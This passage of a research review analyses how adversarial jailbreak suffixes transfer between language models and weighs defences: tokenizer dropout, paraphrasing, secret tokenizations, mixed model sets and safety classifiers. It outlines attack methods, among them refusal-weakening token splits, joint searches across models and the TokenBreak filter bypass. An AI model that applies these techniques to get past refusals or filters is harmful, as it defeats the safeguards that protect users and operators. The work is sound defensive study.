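The correlation of +0.91 depends on which models are included. Wertheizer and colleagues left out Hermes-2, a descendant of Mistral 7B, because it resisted suffixes from related models while its own suffixes worked well on them. Including it lowers the correlation to +0.78. They also grouped models partly by measured similarity, which is why Baichuan 2 appears in the Llama family although Meta did not make it.

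Their full table of transfer rates suggests a simpler explanation for the change of sign. The next table groups the 13 models in the analysis into a Mistral group (Mistral, Zephyr, Starling, OpenChat, NeuralChat and Solar), a Llama group (Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Orca 2 and Baichuan 2) and a pair (Qwen and Yi). The similarity column uses representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how much two models agree on which prompts are close together and which are far apart. The last column averages transfer in both directions.

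| Pairs of models | Similarity (RSA) | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the Mistral group | 0.80 to 1.00 | 49% |
| Both in the Llama group | 0.74 to 0.93 | 8% |
| Qwen and Yi | 0.79 | 17% |
| Mistral group and Llama group | 0.08 to 0.14 | 26% |
| Mistral group and Qwen or Yi | 0.11 to 0.14 | 29% |
| Llama group and Qwen or Yi | 0.72 to 0.84 | 8% |

Transfer is highest in pairs where a model from the Mistral group can be the target, both within and across families. This makes the correlation between similarity and transfer positive within families, where the Mistral pairs are the most similar, and negative across families, where pairs that include a Mistral model are the least similar.

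This grouping alone could produce much of the +0.91 correlation. Of the 26 pairs within families, 15 are Mistral pairs, and all 15 have higher transfer than any of the other 11. If they also have the 15 highest CKA scores, the correlation would be about +0.73 even if CKA were unrelated to transfer within each group.

Comparing different sources on the same targets removes most of this distortion. On targets in the Mistral group, suffixes from the Mistral group worked for 49% of requests and suffixes from the Llama group for 43%. On targets in the Llama group, the figures were 9% for Mistral suffixes and 8% for Llama suffixes. Coming from the same group as the target therefore helped a little on Mistral targets and not at all on Llama targets.

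Very closely related models are an exception. Starling and OpenChat have almost identical activations on harmful prompts, with an RSA of 1.00 after rounding. Suffixes from each model worked on the other for 73% to 78% of requests, about as often as on the model they came from. Suffixes from any other model worked on Starling or OpenChat for at most 58% of requests.

In the same data, a shared tokenizer gave no advantage in attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna or Orca 2, which all use the same one. On Vicuna, suffixes from the other two models worked for 8% and 9% of requests, while those from the 16 source models with other tokenizers averaged 14%. On Orca 2, the average success rate was 25% for suffixes from models with the same tokenizer and 26% for the rest. Llama 2 resisted at least 99% of attacks from every other model.

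The table of transfer rates has no row for requests without a suffix, so some of NeuralChat's 60% to 82% may come from requests it would have answered anyway. The suffixes behind all these rates may also have been poor. Those optimized on Vicuna worked on Vicuna itself for at most 17% of requests, but a new GCG search in the same study, with different software, reached 86%.

The results across families are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues despite the opposite signs. An AUROC compares jailbreaks on the same target, so a target that resists nearly everything can still have a high value. An attack success rate depends on how vulnerable the target is, so differences between targets can hide the effect of similarity. To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues used harmless instructions, which do not trigger refusals, while Wertheizer and colleagues used harmful ones. The attacks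 also differ, because a strategy such as role-play is not fitted to one model's weights in the way a GCG suffix is.

### Pushing internal activations apart

Wertheizer and colleagues believe that similarity causes transfer, and they built a defence on this idea. They trained a small add-on that makes a model's activations on harmful prompts less like those of a second model, the anchor. The training also moves these activations towards refusal and keeps the model's responses to harmless prompts unchanged. It used 30 harmful prompts and no adversarial suffixes.

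They tested the defence with suffixes from all 20 source models. It reduced Mistral 7B's compliance from 36% of the attacks to 1.1%. The four other models they defended (Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and Phi-3 14B) had complied with only 1% to 3% before the defence, so Mistral accounts for nearly all of the measured benefit. On a separate set of requests from HarmBench, the compliance rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0% for Mistral but rose from 5.4% to 6.4% for Qwen1.5.

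One of the paper's control experiments contradicts the idea that similarity drives transfer, which the drop on Mistral seems to support. When Wertheizer and colleagues switched off only the part of the defence that pushes the activations apart, no attack from another model succeeded. The CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts was 0.58 in that version and 0.28 in the final one, so the version more similar to its anchor was also slightly safer. However, it refused many more harmless requests on sensitive subjects, with a refusal rate 32 percentage points above the original model's, compared with four points in the final version. Pushing the activations apart thus seems to have made the defence more selective, while the training towards refusal was enough to stop the transferred attacks.

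The defended models remained vulnerable to attackers who had their weights or could query them repeatedly. The table shows success rates in percent, before and after the defence, for attacks optimized directly on each model.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | Phi-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2 → 2 | 76 → 40 | 86 → 54 | 42 → 10 | 54 → 42 |
| PAIR | 50 → 0 | 76 → 66 | 54 → 40 | 20 → 18 | 48 → 38 |
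| TAP | 50 → 42 | 58 → 58 | 70 → 56 | 14 → 12 | 48 → 48 |

The defence had little effect on TAP's readable prompts. It also did little to protect Vicuna and Qwen1.5 from attacks on their embeddings, which still succeeded more than 85% of the time, although these attacks require the model's weights.

### Safety training in the target

If the target matters more than the source, the target's later training is a likely reason. Hermes-2 and NeuralChat both descend from Mistral 7B and share its tokenizer, and their activations on harmful prompts are very similar, with an RSA of 0.97. Yet suffixes from other models worked for 8% to 19% of requests on Hermes-2 and for 60% to 82% on NeuralChat. Neither the tokenizer nor overall similarity can explain this gap. A small difference in how the two models connect harmful prompts to refusal could explain it, since such a difference would barely change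 a similarity measure averaged over whole activations.

In another experiment, Wertheizer and colleagues optimized suffixes on Mistral 7B for one request and tested them on others. Suffixes optimized for only ten steps worked for 30% of the other requests, compared with 36% after 500 steps. The ten-step suffixes were barely optimized, so much of their success probably came from Mistral's weak resistance to odd text in general. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, suffixes worked for fewer than 1% of requests they were not made for.

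The type of safety training predicts transfer less reliably. Preference-trained models resisted suffixes best in Meade and colleagues' tests, but Qwen2.5 3B was the easiest to break of the four models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, despite two kinds of preference training. Vicuna, which has had none, was harder to break than Qwen on the requests it refused without a suffix. The content of the preference data and how much of it dealt with harmful requests presumably matter more than which method was used.

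Explaining failed attacks by strong safety training can also be circular, because researchers often call a model's safety training strong on the grounds that attacks fail on it. An independent measure would help, such as the success rate of attacks optimized directly on the target. By that measure, safety training does not explain the results well for the five models that Wertheizer and colleagues defended. Before the defence, direct GCG attacks succeeded for 86% of requests on Vicuna, 76% on Mistral, 54% on Phi-3 and 42% on Qwen1.5. But transferred suffixes worked for 36% on Mistral and for no more than 3% on the other three. Only Llama 3 resisted both kinds of attack.

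Vicuna's low rate is especially hard to explain because its safety training is weak, two of the source models share its tokenizer, and Eddoubi and colleagues measured transfer rates of 15% to 25% on it. Differences in suffix quality or test setup are plausible causes. Repeating the transfer test with suffixes from the more successful search would show how much these differences matter.

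## Tokenizer-based defences and mixed sets of models

An operator can use tokenization as a defence in two ways. The first is to make a model's tokenizer split the input in an unusual way, so that an adversarial suffix loses some of the tokens the attacker's search chose. The second is to run several models with different tokenizers, so that one suffix is unlikely to work on all of them. Researchers have tested the first defence directly, though mostly on models from 2023. The benefit of the second depends on how often an attack that works on one model also works on the others.

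### Skipping merges at random

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried BPE-dropout. A BPE tokenizer normally applies all its merges in order. With dropout, it skips some of them at random, so words end up in smaller pieces and the same text can split differently each time. The vocabulary and the model's weights stay the same.

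The toy tokenizer needs four merges to split "lowest" into "low" and "est", ignoring the end-of-word mark. If it skips each merge with a probability of 0.4 and never retries a skipped merge, it produces the usual split only 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the time. Skipping the merge of "l" and "o", for example, leaves "l", "o", "w" and "est".

Jain and colleagues expected this to harm suffixes more than ordinary text, because a suffix may depend on a particular combination of tokens, whereas models have seen many misspelled and broken-up words in training. To test this, they ran GCG jointly on Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B, which share a tokenizer, and tried the resulting suffixes on both models and on Falcon 7B, which has a different vocabulary. Of the dropout rates they tested, 0.4 worked best. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over four runs because the splits are random.

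| Model | Suffix, usual split | Suffix, random split | No suffix, usual split | No suffix, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco 7B | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon 7B | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

The Falcon row provides little evidence about the defence. Falcon answered 78% of the harmful requests without a suffix and 70% with one, so the defence had no successful attack to disrupt.

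The other two rows help separate the effect of tokens from that of weights, because the weights did not change. On Vicuna, the suffixes raised the success rate by 73 points with the usual split and by 41 with random splits. On Guanaco, the gain fell from 64 points to 19. The suffixes therefore depended partly on their exact tokens, but more than half of their effect on Vicuna remained. Dropout is an imperfect substitute for a different tokenizer, because it produces splits that were rare or absent in the model's training and breaks up the request as well as the suffix.

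The defence also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Smaller pieces also mean more tokens per prompt, which take longer to process and fill more of the context window.

Two other defences in the same study stopped more attacks. Having GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered answer quality by about 10% to 15%. A filter that blocks text to which the model assigns very low probability caught practically all the suffixes, but also flagged almost one in ten ordinary prompts.

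Changing a few characters can also disable a suffix. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defence that sends a model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of its responses. With some kinds of alteration, changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters reduced the success rate below 1%. Changing a character alters both the text and the tokens, so this result does not show whether the suffix depended on its text or its tokens.

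### Attackers who know about the defence

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the tokenizer skips merges, and found that this knowledge did not help much. They optimized strings made only of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves almost nothing to split. With random splits, these strings worked for 11% of requests on Vicuna, the same rate as with no attack, and for 50% on Guanaco, slightly below the 52% for ordinary suffixes.

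The test was weak, though, because the researchers tried only one kind of string and optimized it without dropout. A stronger attacker could score each candidate under many random splits and keep the one with the best average, much as Nurlanov and colleagues scored candidates under several tokenizers. Such a search would favour strings that work however the tokenizer splits them.

Randomness also gives an attacker a new chance with every attempt. If a suffix had a 52% chance of working under each new split, the probability that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.48³, or about 89%. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder to break than others, but a service that allows repeated attempts would still get less protection than the single-attempt rate suggests.

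Re-tokenization may not affect newer attacks much. *GhostPrompt* (2026) reports that it lowered an attack's success rate by less than 10% on models that read images. The search for that attack used the target model itself, so the result doesn't show how well the attack transfers.

### Keeping the tokenizer secret

An operator could instead split text in a fixed but private way. Secrecy would not hinder an attacker who relies on transfer from an unrelated model, since that search never uses the target's tokenizer. Zou and colleagues found suffixes that worked on GPT-3.5 without needing its tokenizer. Secrecy could matter more to an operator who runs an open model. An attacker can download the same model and search on it, but a private way of splitting text would make the attacker's copy match the target less closely.

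Research on privacy offers the closest evidence on secret token schemes. *Protecting Privacy in Classifiers by Token Manipulation* (Harel, Elboher and Pinter, 2024) tested replacing tokens with others, using a mapping, to hide the original text from a remote classifier. Some mappings were simple to apply, but they greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, and a sophisticated attacker could reconstruct them. The study did not involve jailbreaks, but it suggests that a model would find it hard to perform well with a secret way of splitting text into tokens unless the operator trained it to use that split, and that the split might not stay secret.

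### Unusual splits can also weaken refusals

Random splits also made Vicuna answer more of the harmful requests that had no suffix, 11% compared with 6% for the usual split. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokens but works less well when the tokens change.

Geh and colleagues studied this effect in small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They first asked the models 15 ordinary questions, split into tokens in many ways. Accuracy declined gradually as the splits moved further from the canonical one, so the models still understood much of the text. They then gave the models harmful requests in unusual splits. The models refused these less reliably, although the text itself was unchanged.

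Searching for the most effective splits raised the average StrongREJECT score on a standard set of requests from 0.023 to 0.275 on Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 on Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 on OLMo 2. Separate safety filters also missed more requests. Llama Guard failed to flag 3.3% of the requests in their canonical split and 16.2% in altered splits.

Geh and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the amount of training data. During pretraining, a model is trained on so much text that it learns the meaning of many unusual splits. Safety training uses far less data, nearly all of it in canonical splits, so refusal does not generalize as widely. They think a full solution may require developers to include safety in pretraining.

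A simpler defence for hosted models is to accept only text. The service's tokenizer then always produces the canonical split, and an attacker cannot choose another. A service that accepts token IDs can convert them to text and tokenize it again, but this can lose information because some vocabularies contain different tokens with the same text. Gemma 2's vocabulary has 8,381 such pairs. Neither measure helps with open models, since anyone who runs one controls its input.

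An operator who adds dropout gives up part of this protection by deliberately feeding the model unusual splits. Random splits are much less dangerous than splits an attacker has searched for, and in Jain and colleagues' test the success rate without a suffix rose by only two points on Guanaco and fell on Falcon. Still, the defence could make plain harmful requests succeed more often, even if it makes suffixes less effective.

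### Training on many splits

Jain and colleagues proposed using dropout during fine-tuning as well, so that models would learn to refuse harmful requests however the text is split into tokens. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on ordinary questions. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on puzzles about the letters in words, using either canonical or random splits.

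After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of the questions correctly when they were split canonically. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% with random splits and to 6.1% with splits found by searching for ones that would mislead it. After training on uniformly random splits, it answered 69.6% correctly against the same kind of search. Accuracy on canonical splits stayed about the same, and the training added no computation when the model was in use.

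The results depended on which splits the training covered. An earlier method repeatedly divides a token into two smaller ones. It cannot split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if the vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution", because its first division would have to produce one of them. Steger and colleagues' methods can also produce such splits, and models trained with them resisted the search better. Showing the model ten examples in random splits, without any training, helped only a little.

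The experiment covers question answering, so it is unknown whether the same training would make refusals equally robust. If it did, it could also remove some of the protection that a different tokenizer offers. A model that responds the same way to every split of a text will respond the same way to a suffix from another model, even if the two models tokenize it differently. The training would have to teach the model to refuse requests that carry such suffixes, not just to read them better.

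### Filters that read text differently

A safety classifier that screens messages before they reach the main model often has a different tokenizer from that model. An attacker can exploit the difference by altering words so that the classifier mislabels the message but the main model still responds to its original meaning.

The Hacker News (2025) reported on TokenBreak, an attack of this kind that worked on classifiers using BPE or WordPiece but not on those using Unigram. A plausible reason is that BPE and WordPiece follow fixed steps, so a small change in a word can alter all its tokens. Unigram compares complete ways of splitting the text and picks the most probable one, which makes it more likely to keep a familiar word intact.

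TokenBreak recommends using Unigram classifiers where possible, training classifiers on altered examples and checking how the tokenizer splits suspicious text. Tokenization method usually goes with model family, so other differences between the classifiers could have contributed to the result. But the paper shows that mixing tokenizers can create a weakness, since an attacker only needs a message that the filter interprets less accurately than the model behind it.

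A different defence prevents users from forging the control tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Some software converts a typed copy of such a marker into the real control token. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) describes a tokenizer that always splits typed markers into ordinary tokens, so that no text can produce a control token. A model may still recognize the marker's wording, so the paper compares the same injected instruction after real control tokens, after markers split into ordinary tokens, and without any marker. The defence can help only to the extent that the forgery depends on the control tokens rather than the wording.

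### One suffix and three models

Suppose an operator runs three models with different tokenizers, and an adversarial suffix works for 80% of harmful requests on model A, 20% on model B and 2% on model C. How much the mixture helps depends on how the operator uses the models.

If the operator sends each request to one model at random, the suffix works for the average of the three rates, 34%. If the attacker can try all three models and needs only one harmful answer, all three must refuse for the attack to fail. If success on one model is independent of success on the others, the attack works with a probability of

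1 − (0.20 × 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.843,

or about 84%. If the service gives an answer only when A and C both comply, the rate under independence is 0.80 × 0.02, or 1.6%. It can never exceed 2%, because C complies with only 2% of requests. The table adds two stricter rules and shows the lowest and highest rates that are possible if successes are not independent.

| Arrangement | Rate if independent | Possible range |
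|---|---|---|
| Model C alone | 2% | 2% |
| One model, chosen at random | 34% | 34% |
| Attacker tries all three, needs one | 84.3% | 80% to 100% |
| At least two of the three must comply | 17.4% | 1% to 22% |
| A and C must both comply | 1.6% | 0% to 2% |
| All three must comply | 0.3% | 0% to 2% |

Three of the mixed arrangements are worse than using model C alone. Random assignment exposes many users to the weaker models, and a majority vote lets A and B overrule C. In the third, the operator automatically passes refused requests to another model, which gives the attacker all three attempts without extra effort. Requiring A and C to agree improves on C alone by less than half a percentage point if the two models fail independently, because A stops few attacks.

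The stricter rules also block more harmless requests. If each model wrongly refuses 5% of them, and these errors are independent, a rule that requires all three to comply blocks 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. It also requires three models to process each request.

A mixture has a clearer benefit for an organisation that worries about many services failing at once. Suppose it runs three services on copies of one model, and a suffix works on that model for 34% of requests. If sampling does not make the copies behave differently, the suffix works on all three services for those same requests. With models A, B and C, the average rate is still 34%, so the average service is no safer, but the suffix works on all three services for at most 2% of requests. The models could share a tokenizer and still give this benefit, provided they fail on different requests.

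### Failures that occur together

Independence is the most convenient assumption in these calculations and probably the least realistic. For two models with success rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that an attack works on both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between success on one and success on the other. If both rates are 10%, the attack works on both models 1% of the time when the correlation is zero, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. At a correlation of 1, the second model adds no protection.

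Attack success is likely to be positively correlated across models. Some harmful requests are easier to get past every model, for instance because they sound less alarming. Developers also train on similar text and often on each other's published safety data, so an attack that overcomes one model's training may also overcome another's.

Russinovich replayed prompt injections on two models with different tokenizers, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The attacks worked on both models in 4.0% of the tests, compared with about 0.5% expected if successes on the two models were independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.53. About six in ten of the attacks that worked on gpt-oss also worked on Qwen3.

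A service that acted only when both models complied would have reduced the success rate from 6.8% on gpt-oss alone to 4.0%, a much smaller reduction than if the models failed independently. These attacks were mostly readable text, which a change of tokenizer should affect least. Success with gibberish suffixes may be less correlated between models. An operator could test this by running the same attacks on every model in the set and recording which requests each attack succeeds on, since separate success rates do not show whether the successes overlap.

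The correlation also depends on the attacker, who can look for strings that work on several models at once. Suppose each candidate string has a 10% chance of working on model D and, independently, a 10% chance of working on model E. Only 1% of candidates work on both, but an attacker who tests 300 candidates on both models has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that does. An optimized search would need fewer tests than random guessing because it improves its candidates as it goes.

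Different vocabularies slow such a joint search but do not prevent it. The attacker needs a way to test candidates, and can do this privately with open models. With hosted models, hundreds of attempts at the same request would appear in the operator's logs, and limits on repeated attempts could stop the search. An attacker can avoid this by searching on open models and hoping the result transfers, but that reduces the chance of success.

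### How many tokenizers are in use

An operator who wants models with different tokenizers also has to find out which models' tokenizers differ. There seems to be no complete count for the leading models of late 2026, partly because some companies do not publish their vocabularies. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares thirteen tokenizers from major developers, but the researchers could inspect only eleven. For Claude and Gemini, they could only get token counts from the companies' services.

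OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use the same text vocabulary as its o200k tokenizer, so these thirteen include at most twelve different text vocabularies. An organisation that runs gpt-oss on its own servers alongside an OpenAI model that uses o200k would have two models that split ordinary text in the same way.

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces the origins of nine vocabularies as part of a study of American and British English. Seven are independent. The other two, from Meta's Llama 3.3 and Stability AI's StableLM 2, derive from OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4. StableLM 2 gives all 100,256 base tokens the same numbers as in GPT-4's vocabulary. The researchers also measured how often each tokenizer splits single words and longer passages in exactly the same places as GPT-4's.

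| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Same split as GPT-4, all strings | Same split as GPT-4, model-written passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| StableLM 2 | 100,000 | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 58.6% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 128,000 | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| Mistral Small | 131,000 | 46.1% | 10.0% |
| Falcon 3 | 131,000 | 37.5% | 5.2% |
| Velvet | 127,000 | 22.6% | 9.1% |

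A set that combined GPT-4 with Llama 3.3 would have included models from two developers that split English into tokens in almost the same way. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same company, but their tokenizations of English differ about as much as those of GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3.

The passage measure is much stricter than token consistency because it counts a passage as different if a single boundary moves, so low figures don't necessarily mean large differences. If each token of a 20-token suffix independently had a 95% chance of staying the same, the whole suffix would stay the same only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time, although 95% of its tokens would survive on average. The audit can therefore identify nearly identical tokenizers, but it can't measure how much of a suffix the others would break up.

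Two models can have many of the same tokens even if their developers built the vocabularies separately instead of copying them. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* found a cluster of four older vocabularies that probably overlap because their developers drew on similar web text.

A new model may not have a new tokenizer. Willison (2026) describes an experiment by the programmer William Liu in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, gave identical token counts on each of 31 test files. These models probably share one tokenizer, although OpenAI had not confirmed it. Someone who switched between them to diversify would most likely send them all the same tokens.

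Anthropic's models are the opposite case because the tokenizer changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Willison measured 46% more tokens for one long system prompt, above Anthropic's stated maximum of roughly 35%, but only 8% more for a 30-page document. These counts show that the tokenizer changed, but not how many tokens of a given suffix stayed the same. Anyone comparing jailbreaks on the two versions would also have to account for whatever else Anthropic changed between them.
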